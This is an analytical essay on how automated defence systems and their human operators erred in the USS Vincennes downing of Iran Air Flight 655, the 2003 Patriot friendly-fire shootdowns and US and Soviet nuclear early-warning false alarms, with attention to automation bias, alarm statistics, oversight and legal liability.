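After the Stark missed a threat, the Navy's superiors rewrote the rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained that captains did not have to wait to be shot at and had "an unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people". This attitude was not entirely new. A regional operations order, parts of which date from September 1986, ruled out absorbing a first attack and warned that a suicide attacker would most likely appear to operate normally until the moment of attack.

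A crew that took that last warning literally could not treat any evidence as reassuring. After the shootdown, Crowe argued similarly that an aircraft in a civilian air corridor might be hiding there, and that one with an ordinary transponder code might be disguising itself. Both are possible, but airliners nearly always fly in these corridors and use these codes, while attackers do so only sometimes, so this behaviour is still evidence of an airliner. Counting only lives, with 290 people on the airliner and 37 killed on the Stark, the threshold for firing would have been about an 89% probability that the aircraft was hostile. The rules and briefings encouraged captains to fire at a much lower probability.

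Local orders also required crews to label every aircraft coming out of Iran, including airliners, "unknown assumed enemy". The label alone did not permit them to fire, because the rules required positive identification unless an aircraft showed hostile intent.

The crew's first guess that the aircraft was an F-14 was still reasonable. Bandar Abbas was a joint civilian and military airfield, Iran had moved F-14s there on 25 June, and US intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. F-14s had flown a patrol on each of the previous eight days, six times in the morning. Flight 655 was the only airliner due to leave during those morning hours, and it was 27 minutes late. The crew made more serious mistakes later, when better evidence was available.

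### From take-off to launch

By then the Vincennes was fighting. At 06:15 GMT Iranian gunboats fired on its helicopter, and Captain Will Rogers took the cruiser towards them with another ship, the Elmer Montgomery. The two ships opened fire at 06:43. The airliner took off four minutes later. At 06:50 one of the cruiser's guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. Books and loose equipment fell off the consoles in the combat information center, the room from which Rogers directed the fight.

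The table sets the Aegis record beside the crew's reports and recollections. Distances are in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, transponder code Mode III 6760 | The crew label the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy". The identification supervisor reads the code as 6675 and checks the airline schedule. |
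| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots, still only Mode III 6760 | The supervisor reports a military code, Mode II 1100, and a "possible F-14". |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-defence officer tells the flagship that he intends to engage an F-14 at 20 miles. Another officer calls out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | Rogers holds fire. Some operators later recall that a descent began around here. |
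| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | One operator recalls 7,800 feet and 450 knots. The air-defence officer hears continuous reports of a descent. |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05, believing that the aircraft is diving and accelerating. |

The missiles left the ship 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key. They hit the airliner 21 seconds later, while it was at 13,500 feet and still inside its assigned corridor.

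### How the crew came to see a diving fighter

The first error was in identifying the aircraft. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but Mode II is military, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could transmit it. The supervisor read the Mode II code on a separate indicator, which picks up replies from whatever distance the operator selects. He had set it to Bandar Abbas, and he had to change the setting by hand to follow the departing airliner. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never attached a Mode II code to the airliner, although two other operators later remembered seeing one on their screens.

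The false report of a descent is harder to explain. It came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose own console showed the altitude rising. He was certain that an F-14 was attacking, and he kept interrupting the voice circuit because he feared that his superiors had forgotten the aircraft. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress who is sure of what is happening rejects data that do not fit. Three others supported the coordinator's report, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached that conclusion independently.

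The displays made it easier to mistake a climb for a dive. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on a small readout at each console, so an operator had to compare two readings to tell whether an aircraft was going up or down.

Confusion over track numbers, which operators use to call up an aircraft's data, may also have contributed. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the frigate Sides numbered it 4131. The system matched the two tracks and kept 4131. At 06:51 a British warship, HMS Manchester, joined the data link and transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Some later analysts think someone on the Vincennes looked up the old number and mistook the strike aircraft's data for the airliner's.

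The tapes partly support this theory. One operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when that number belonged to an aircraft flying at 448 knots. That is close to the 445 and 450 knots that two crew members later remembered for the airliner. Both also remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the tapes show for the airliner only after the missiles hit, so they may have been remembering the falling wreckage. Fogarty's team could not reconcile the accounts, and the theory remains plausible but unproven.

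Anyone with an altitude readout could have checked the coordinator's report that the aircraft was descending 1,000 feet per mile. The aircraft was covering a mile every nine or ten seconds, so if the report had been correct, two readings ten seconds apart would have shown a loss of about 1,000 feet. They would actually have shown a gain of about 300 feet. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

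### Why the warnings failed

The crew also took the airliner's silence as a sign of hostility. They sent warnings on a military distress frequency, which airliners do not normally monitor, and on the international civilian one. On the civilian frequency, they addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course and speed. They gave its ground speed, measured by radar, but a pilot's main speed indicator shows airspeed, which may be quite different. A pilot on a routine climb therefore had little reason to think the warnings were meant for him.

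According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, investigators for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, found that only one request for identification was specifically coded for the airliner. This was probably the call in which the Sides quoted the transponder code, about half a minute before Rogers turned the firing key. ICAO also found that the Vincennes could not hear the pilot talk to air traffic controllers. Its only radio for civilian frequencies was tuned to the distress channel, and retuning it could take an hour. Flight 655 made a routine position report at about 06:54.

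Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways pilot had turned on instructions from another US warship and nearly collided with a second civilian aircraft.

Crowe called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency and respond "significantly negligent". The *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) record that its crew were properly qualified. Even if the crew should have been listening, their silence was poor evidence of an attack, because the US command in the Gulf had told arriving ships that neither Iranian military aircraft nor airliners would answer on the military frequency.

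### Who could have stopped the launch

Rogers had the authority and the firing key, but he lacked accurate information and time. He had permission to engage at 20 miles but waited because the aircraft was not emitting radar signals. He was watching the gunboats and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide.

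The air-defence officer beside Rogers had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but did not look at it. He later explained that he had no reason to doubt the men making the reports. He had served on the ship for five years, and Rogers had chosen him for the job because he trusted him. He was also handling the radio link to the flagship. His usual post had gone to a less experienced officer, who was struggling with his console and kept pressing "engage" when prompted to select a weapon. The new arrangement therefore removed a second check on the reports.

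The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" had the right idea but could only suggest it. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the crew carried on as before.

The task force commander aboard the flagship could have refused permission. However, his data-link display was not working, the airline schedules were in another office, and he had no time to verify the reports from the Vincennes. He agreed to the engagement on condition that the crew warned the aircraft first. Because he relied entirely on those reports, his approval was not the independent check it appeared to be.

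The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles away, assessed the aircraft more accurately. Its captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was not a threat because it was not heading for his ship, it was emitting no radar signals, and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Two of his crew identified the aircraft as an airliner and said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson was partly judging the danger to the Sides, though, and had not recognised an airliner himself. Nobody told the Vincennes's crew about either assessment. The Sides had also just come under Rogers's tactical control, so Carlson could have objected but not ordered a halt.

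Iranian controllers might have prevented the encounter by keeping the airliner on the ground. Iran's military had previously warned the civilian tower about fighting, but gave no warning that morning.

### Blame, discipline and compensation

On the day of the shootdown, Crowe told the public much of what the crew had believed. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that he described an aircraft diving at more than 500 mph outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's report corrected all of these claims within seven weeks.

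His superiors disagreed about how much the false descent had mattered. Crist thought the last report of it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. If Crowe was right, the crew would probably have shot down the airliner even with perfect displays, and the rules were more at fault than the readings. Crist's view seems more persuasive, since Rogers had already held fire once because the evidence was incomplete.

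Both endorsed Rogers's decision on the information he had. The decision is harder to defend under the reasonable-commander test, because he could have got the correct altitude from a console beside him. Crowe argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility because its gunboats had started the fight. Iran told the International Court of Justice that the airliner had been in Iranian airspace. Carlson wrote in 1989 that, after watching the Vincennes for a month, he did not consider restraint one of its strengths.

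No officer or sailor faced disciplinary action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Central Command had reported. Snopes' *Did the U.S. Navy Shoot Down an Iranian Passenger Jet in 1988* (2018) confirms that some of the crew later received medals. The Stark's captain had lost his career over a missed threat, while Rogers kept his after a mistaken engagement that killed nearly eight times as many people. Two cases do not establish a policy, but other captains could easily conclude that firing by mistake was safer for their careers than missing a threat.

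Crowe maintained that Aegis had performed as designed and that identifying an aircraft was still a human responsibility. The system did not misclassify the airliner. But Crowe also recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which suggests that the design contributed to the human error.

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims but admitted no legal liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents.

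### Koohi and wartime immunity

Some of the families also sued in US courts. The US government is immune from such suits unless Congress allows them. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims for negligence, but its combatant-activities exception excludes claims arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war.

In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit rejected the families' claims that the government had operated the Vincennes negligently and that the manufacturers had designed Aegis defectively. It held that the exception for combatant activities in "time of war" did not require a formal declaration and covered the fighting in the Gulf. The exception applied whether the crew had hit the intended target or made a mistake.

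The exception does not mention manufacturers, so the court had to extend its logic to them. It reasoned that during combat the military owes no duty of reasonable care to the people against whom it directs force, and that product-liability suits over the weapons would impose such a duty indirectly. No court therefore had to decide whether the missing altitude display was a defect.

The US Supreme Court took a narrower view of contractors' protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided by six votes to three on 22 April 2026. A US soldier injured by a suicide bomber in Afghanistan had sued the contractor that employed the attacker. The majority let the claim proceed because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the contractor's alleged negligence. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that state courts should not judge matters so closely tied to decisions in war.

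The ruling, which did not concern weapons, restated a 1988 test for manufacturers' liability for defective military equipment. A manufacturer is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned of the dangers. If the Navy had approved precise specifications for screens without altitude, a manufacturer that met the other two conditions could not be sued for leaving it out. Software that departed from its specifications because of a coding error would fail the second condition. Manufacturers are also generally not protected if the product was a stock item or if the specifications did not address the defect. Both limits matter if armed forces buy commercial software.

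It is uncertain how far *Hencely* helps the families of people killed by mistake in combat. That case involved an injured US soldier, whereas the court in *Koohi* held that the military owes no duty of care to those it fires on. The *Hencely* majority also accepted that state law may have to yield where a suit challenges the military's own decision. Firing a missile is such a decision, but writing the faulty code that misled the officer arguably is not. Claimants would still have to prove that the defect caused the launch. In the case of Flight 655, the manufacturers could have pointed to the Aegis tapes, which showed the correct altitude.

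## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the first error was in the software, which falsely indicated incoming missiles. On the Vincennes 15 years earlier, the crew got the airliner's altitude wrong even though the computer had it right. Between the two Patriot shootdowns, the pilot of a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to him.

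A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which a small crew runs engagements. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

### Classification and the two firing modes

Patriot's computer sorts objects mainly by how they fly. A ballistic missile falls steeply along an arc, while an anti-radiation missile homes in on the radar. An aircraft descending towards an airfield near the battery can look much like an anti-radiation missile. The computer also checks whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. As with Flight 655, silence is weak evidence of an attack. In this case, a friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its transponder is broken.

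John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode Patriot holds fire unless an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

Suppose an operator correctly identifies eight out of every ten tracks and does nothing about the other two. Faced with ten real missiles and ten false tracks, the operator in semi-automatic mode lets two missiles through and fires on no false tracks. In automatic mode, the operator lets no missiles through but, by the same inaction, allows the system to fire on two false tracks. If the operator instead approves whatever the computer recommends, the system fires on all ten false tracks in either mode.

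The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US missile defence system of the 1970s built to intercept missiles at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are far more aircraft and far more ways to misidentify them. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step.

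Patriot's worst failure in the 1991 Gulf War was missing a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 US soldiers. A timing error had built up in a Patriot computer during long continuous operation. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, specialists had already written a fix but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without a restart. Hawley thinks the Army was still too pleased with Patriot after the war, and that this complacency led it to rely on automatic mode.

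### The Tornado, 23 March

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and launched. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both crew members.

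The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry, which found that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and that the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the types Iraq was known to have.

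Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that might not show up in the cockpit. The Patriot battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the battery did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though having them would not have helped if the power failure had silenced the whole transponder.

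The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder.

According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may start from different moments. With a minute, the crew could perhaps have asked the neighbouring battery what it saw, but with ten seconds they could do little except trust the symbol or wait. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the board believed the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to react quickly,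 engage early and trust the system.

Self-defence rules allowed the launch. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence. The British board identified a much wider range of causes, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and a return route that took no account of where the Patriot batteries were. The Tornado's crew had a procedure for flying with a failed transponder, but could not follow it because they did not know theirs had failed.

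### The F-16, 24 March

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-homing missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. US Central Command said this happened on Monday, 24 March, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. *Machine Failing* dates it to 25 March, the day the command announced it.

The pilot believed that he was attacking an enemy missile battery. Official accounts omit how the Patriot system classified the F-16, the state of the aircraft's transponder, and how much time the pilot had. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims, without citing a source, that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If this is true, nobody was at the controls to veto a launch.

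Other pilots had used slower methods to escape a Patriot radar. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the airpower analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that aircrews caught by one dropped chaff to confuse it, manoeuvred hard and called the AWACS radar aircraft to get the battery to break its lock. For the call to work, the pilot had to know that the radar was American, and the message had to pass through at least one other crew before the battery fired. The F-16 pilot could disable the radar himself, but he risked killing the soldiers who ran it.

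### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which in practice meant consenting to fire.

On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Patriot radars that work close together and follow the same aircraft can interfere with each other and create such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted the batteries to prepare, and had forgotten or never known that they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first launcher to become available fired. Near the supposed target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which picked up Lieutenant Nathan White's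 F/A-18, and the missile killed him.

An IFF query offered little protection, because a real ballistic missile would not have answered either. The communication link between headquarters and the batteries carried the order, but the director was not thinking of the batteries' firing mode when he gave it. He had no separate chance to approve the launch, and once the missile was in the air, the only way to stop it was to abort it in flight.

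An Army board later concluded that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile, and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board is right that a halt was technically possible, but a man who has not meant to fire must first realise that a missile is on its way, which uses up some of the few seconds he has to abort it.

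Central Command took more than 20 months to publish its investigation (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). White's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the operators responsible and wanted nobody punished.

Information about false tracks did sometimes reach a crew in time. The Register (2004) published an eyewitness account of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, who burst in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The crew paid attention to him even though he was a contractor outside the chain of command.

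### Millions of chances to be wrong

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force to review Patriot's performance. Patriot had done very well as a missile defence. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success, and none caused damage or casualties.

The trouble lay in how few missiles there were among the friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days and deployed about 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery had observed every flight once, the number of observations would have been

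41,000 × 60 = 2,460,000.

If each observation had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a shootdown, the expected number of shootdowns would be 2.46. The probability of at least one would be 1 − e^(−2.46), or about 91%. The two actual losses correspond to one error in about 1.2 million observations.

Each battery could track only some of the flights, so there were fewer observations than this and the error rate was higher. If an average of three batteries tracked each flight, there were 123,000 observations and one error per 61,500. Testers would need about 184,000 tracks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. Yet Army tests had revealed misclassified tracks before the war. The errors were therefore probably concentrated in particular conditions, such as when an aircraft with a silent transponder descended towards a battery, and a single average rate hides this.

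The same figures show how far a crew should have trusted an alarm. If the software had recognised all nine missiles but mistaken one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so only 18% of alarms would have been right. With one mistake in 10,000 flights, about 69% would have been right. For 95% to be right, the software could have mistaken no more than about one flight in 87,000.

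Even with an 18% chance that the target is a missile, firing may be the better choice if the crew can do nothing else. Suppose that firing on a jet would kill one pilot and that letting a missile through would kill 28 soldiers, as in the barracks at Dhahran. Counting lives alone, firing is then better whenever the chance of a missile is above 1/29, or about 3.4%. Simply telling crews to be more cautious would let real missiles through, so it is better to reduce false alarms and give crews a way to check them.

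The problem was worse for anti-radiation missiles. The task force's public summary mentions no Iraqi attack with one. If Iraq made no such attack, every anti-radiation missile symbol on a Patriot screen was a false alarm, however well the software could recognise a real one.

The task force identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the members were puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Air defence systems did not share and match their tracks well, which could leave a battery operating almost alone. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack much better than a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The task force recommended better identification, safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control.

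### Hawley's research on vigilance and trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

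They traced the problem to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated whatever they could and left operators the rest, without testing whether people could do it. The Army knew that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but neither fully fixed this nor taught crews about it. After 1991 it also cut crews' training and put less experienced soldiers at the controls. Its own board of inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

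Hawley calls the result automation bias. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he writes that it leads to poor monitoring and usually to "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". A person who mostly watches gets little practice at stepping in, is slow to notice unusual events, and then needs time to work out what they are. Long periods without error make checking seem pointless. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the formal rules are.

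He says he warned the Army about all this in an unpublished 1992 paper. He wants to keep automatic mode because a mass ballistic missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. A crew that trusts the machine too little can also cause a disaster.

*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, since they had very little time or information with which to overrule the computer. It mainly blames the development process, in which Raytheon and the Army settled the design first and tested it with soldiers only when it was too late to change it. This is persuasive for the ghost track, which even an attentive crew could not have prevented. It is less convincing for the Tornado, because the British board thought that a short delay would probably have prevented the shootdown. A crew taught to expect false alarms might have waited, though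 this would have taken some courage with an apparent missile coming at them.

### The cost of stopping every battery

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war.

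The restriction did no harm, because no more missiles came that Patriot would have had to engage. Hawley points out that this was luck. Patriot had made all nine of its missile engagements in roughly the first two weeks. At the same pace, about ten more missiles would have threatened defended areas in the rest of the task force's 30 days, with little to stop them. Unrestricted batteries would have shot down about two more friendly aircraft in that time. Iraq's launches would probably have slowed as US troops advanced, but nobody knew by how much when commanders gave the order. They accepted an unknown number of missed threats to prevent further wrong engagements.

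Commanders could have imposed a narrower restriction earlier, after the Tornado was shot down, by barring batteries from firing at supposed anti-radiation missiles unless headquarters confirmed the threat. This would have weakened the defense very little if Iraq was not using such missiles. But it would not have saved White, because the ghost track looked like a ballistic missile, the target for which waiting was most dangerous.

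### Changes since 2003

The Army replaced the standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe. Operators must now explicitly consent to an engagement when Weapon Safe is on, and bringing a launcher to ready no longer counts as consent. The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions and tested a larger command post, hoping its staff would have a better picture of the airspace than a two-person crew in a van.

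In a 2006 test of software meant to correct the faults of 2003, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often, and Hawley found many of the same human errors. Several years later, the Pentagon's testing chief, J. Michael Gilmore, warned that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

By 2017 instructors were using incidents like those of 2003 in training and teaching crews how to question the computer's classification. But Hawley reported that courses were not much longer than before and that soldiers still left the job before they had mastered it. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot.

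The RAF's commander recommended that every aircraft test its identification transponder after take-off by exchanging signals with a control authority, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover all types of failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out these changes in 2004. The US military was developing Mode 5, a newer form of IFF, while the task force was working. In 2024 *Machine Failing* acknowledged the upgrades to Patriot's software and displays, but said the Army and its contractors had not fixed the underlying problems in how they develop such systems.

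## False alarms in nuclear early warning

During the Cold War, officers watching for a nuclear attack usually had several minutes and more than one kind of sensor to check a warning, while the Patriot crews of 2003 had a minute at most and little to check their screens against. The Cold War officers handled serious false alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983 without firing a missile, although popular accounts get some of the details wrong.

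### The US warning system

US satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, calls this use of two kinds of sensor an important cross-check, since a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast much less.

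The sensors sent data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. If the data looked threatening, duty officers at the four posts held a conference call. Senior commanders joined for a "threat assessment conference", and the president joined for a "missile attack conference".

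Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 147 calls about possible threats to North America, or about one every four days. Four led to a threat assessment conference and none to a missile attack conference. One of the four followed a radar report on 3 October 1979 of a missile off the Oregon coast. The object was a rocket body falling out of orbit. The Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he later wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

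### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live system, which automatically passed it to the other command posts. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) instead traces the data to software that was testing NORAD's computers, and adds that NORAD's commander later acknowledged the exact failure could not be reproduced.

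Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Carter. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. The Pentagon's deputy director for operations still called a threat assessment conference, whose members judged the attack false less than six minutes after the alarm began. They saw no need for a missile attack conference, so nobody asked the president for a decision. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the assessment at eight minutes. Odom had estimated the previous month that a missile launched from a submarine could land within that time.

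NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that none had, but Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had some reason to play the incident down, but he was writing in secret to the president, and he reported SAC's precautions openly when the next alarm came.

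### A faulty chip, 1980

On 28 May 1980 the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the reserve centre's display showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, though NORAD began looking for the fault. The fault returned on 3 June. The analyst Pavel Podvig reconstructs that night in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), using declassified documents that differ on some details.

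| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. |
| 02:27 | SAC's duty controller orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch. The crews soon shut down their engines but stay on board. |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles. |
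| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference. A display soon shows 220 missiles that have already landed. |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 02:49 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference. |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally states that there is no attack. |
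| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert, a minute after the conference closes. |

NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see the false numbers NORAD was sending.

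SAC and the Pentagon could also see the output of the satellites and some radars directly, and it showed nothing. According to the Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), duty officers therefore knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. The numbers also differed from post to post and followed no plausible pattern of attack.

Robert Gates, a former White House aide, recounts in his memoirs that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report an attack by about 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski had decided to wait for confirmation before calling the president. A minute before Brzezinski planned to make that call, Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive placed this story in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June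 is more likely, because the 1979 alarm came during the working day and the numbers resemble the 200 and 2,020 on SAC's display. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski came closer than anyone else in either US case to holding back the alarm alone.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had judged the data correctly and that the United States had therefore come nowhere near starting a nuclear war. GAO, however, told Congress in 1985 that the forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Podvig is also more critical than the senators, and sees no good reason for calling a threat assessment conference nine minutes after NORAD had dismissed the data. The senators say the duty officer wanted to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the conference prompted Pacific Command to launch its aircraft.

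The events of 6 June support Podvig's argument. NORAD was running its computers the same way it had on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault, and the fault recurred. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, and took 17 minutes to end the alert, although NORAD had formally ruled out an attack in less than four. Podvig infers that a human in the loop guarantees little if that person is following a checklist that doesn't say what to do when nobody trusts the display.

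NORAD afterwards changed the format of the test messages and gave its staff a screen showing what NORAD was sending. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that the military had also spent $16 million on a separate test site after the 1979 alarm.

### Petrov and the satellites, 1983

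Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) describes a tense autumn in which the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was planning a nuclear exercise. Petrov was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko. The Soviet military had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

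The satellites reported a missile launched from the United States, then four more (Sweeney (2022), *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, retelling a 1999 newspaper report). Petrov had a few minutes to assess them. Soviet radars could not yet check the reports because they could detect a missile only after it rose above the horizon. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he distrusted the new system, though he also put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. The radars never detected any missiles. The usual explanation is that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

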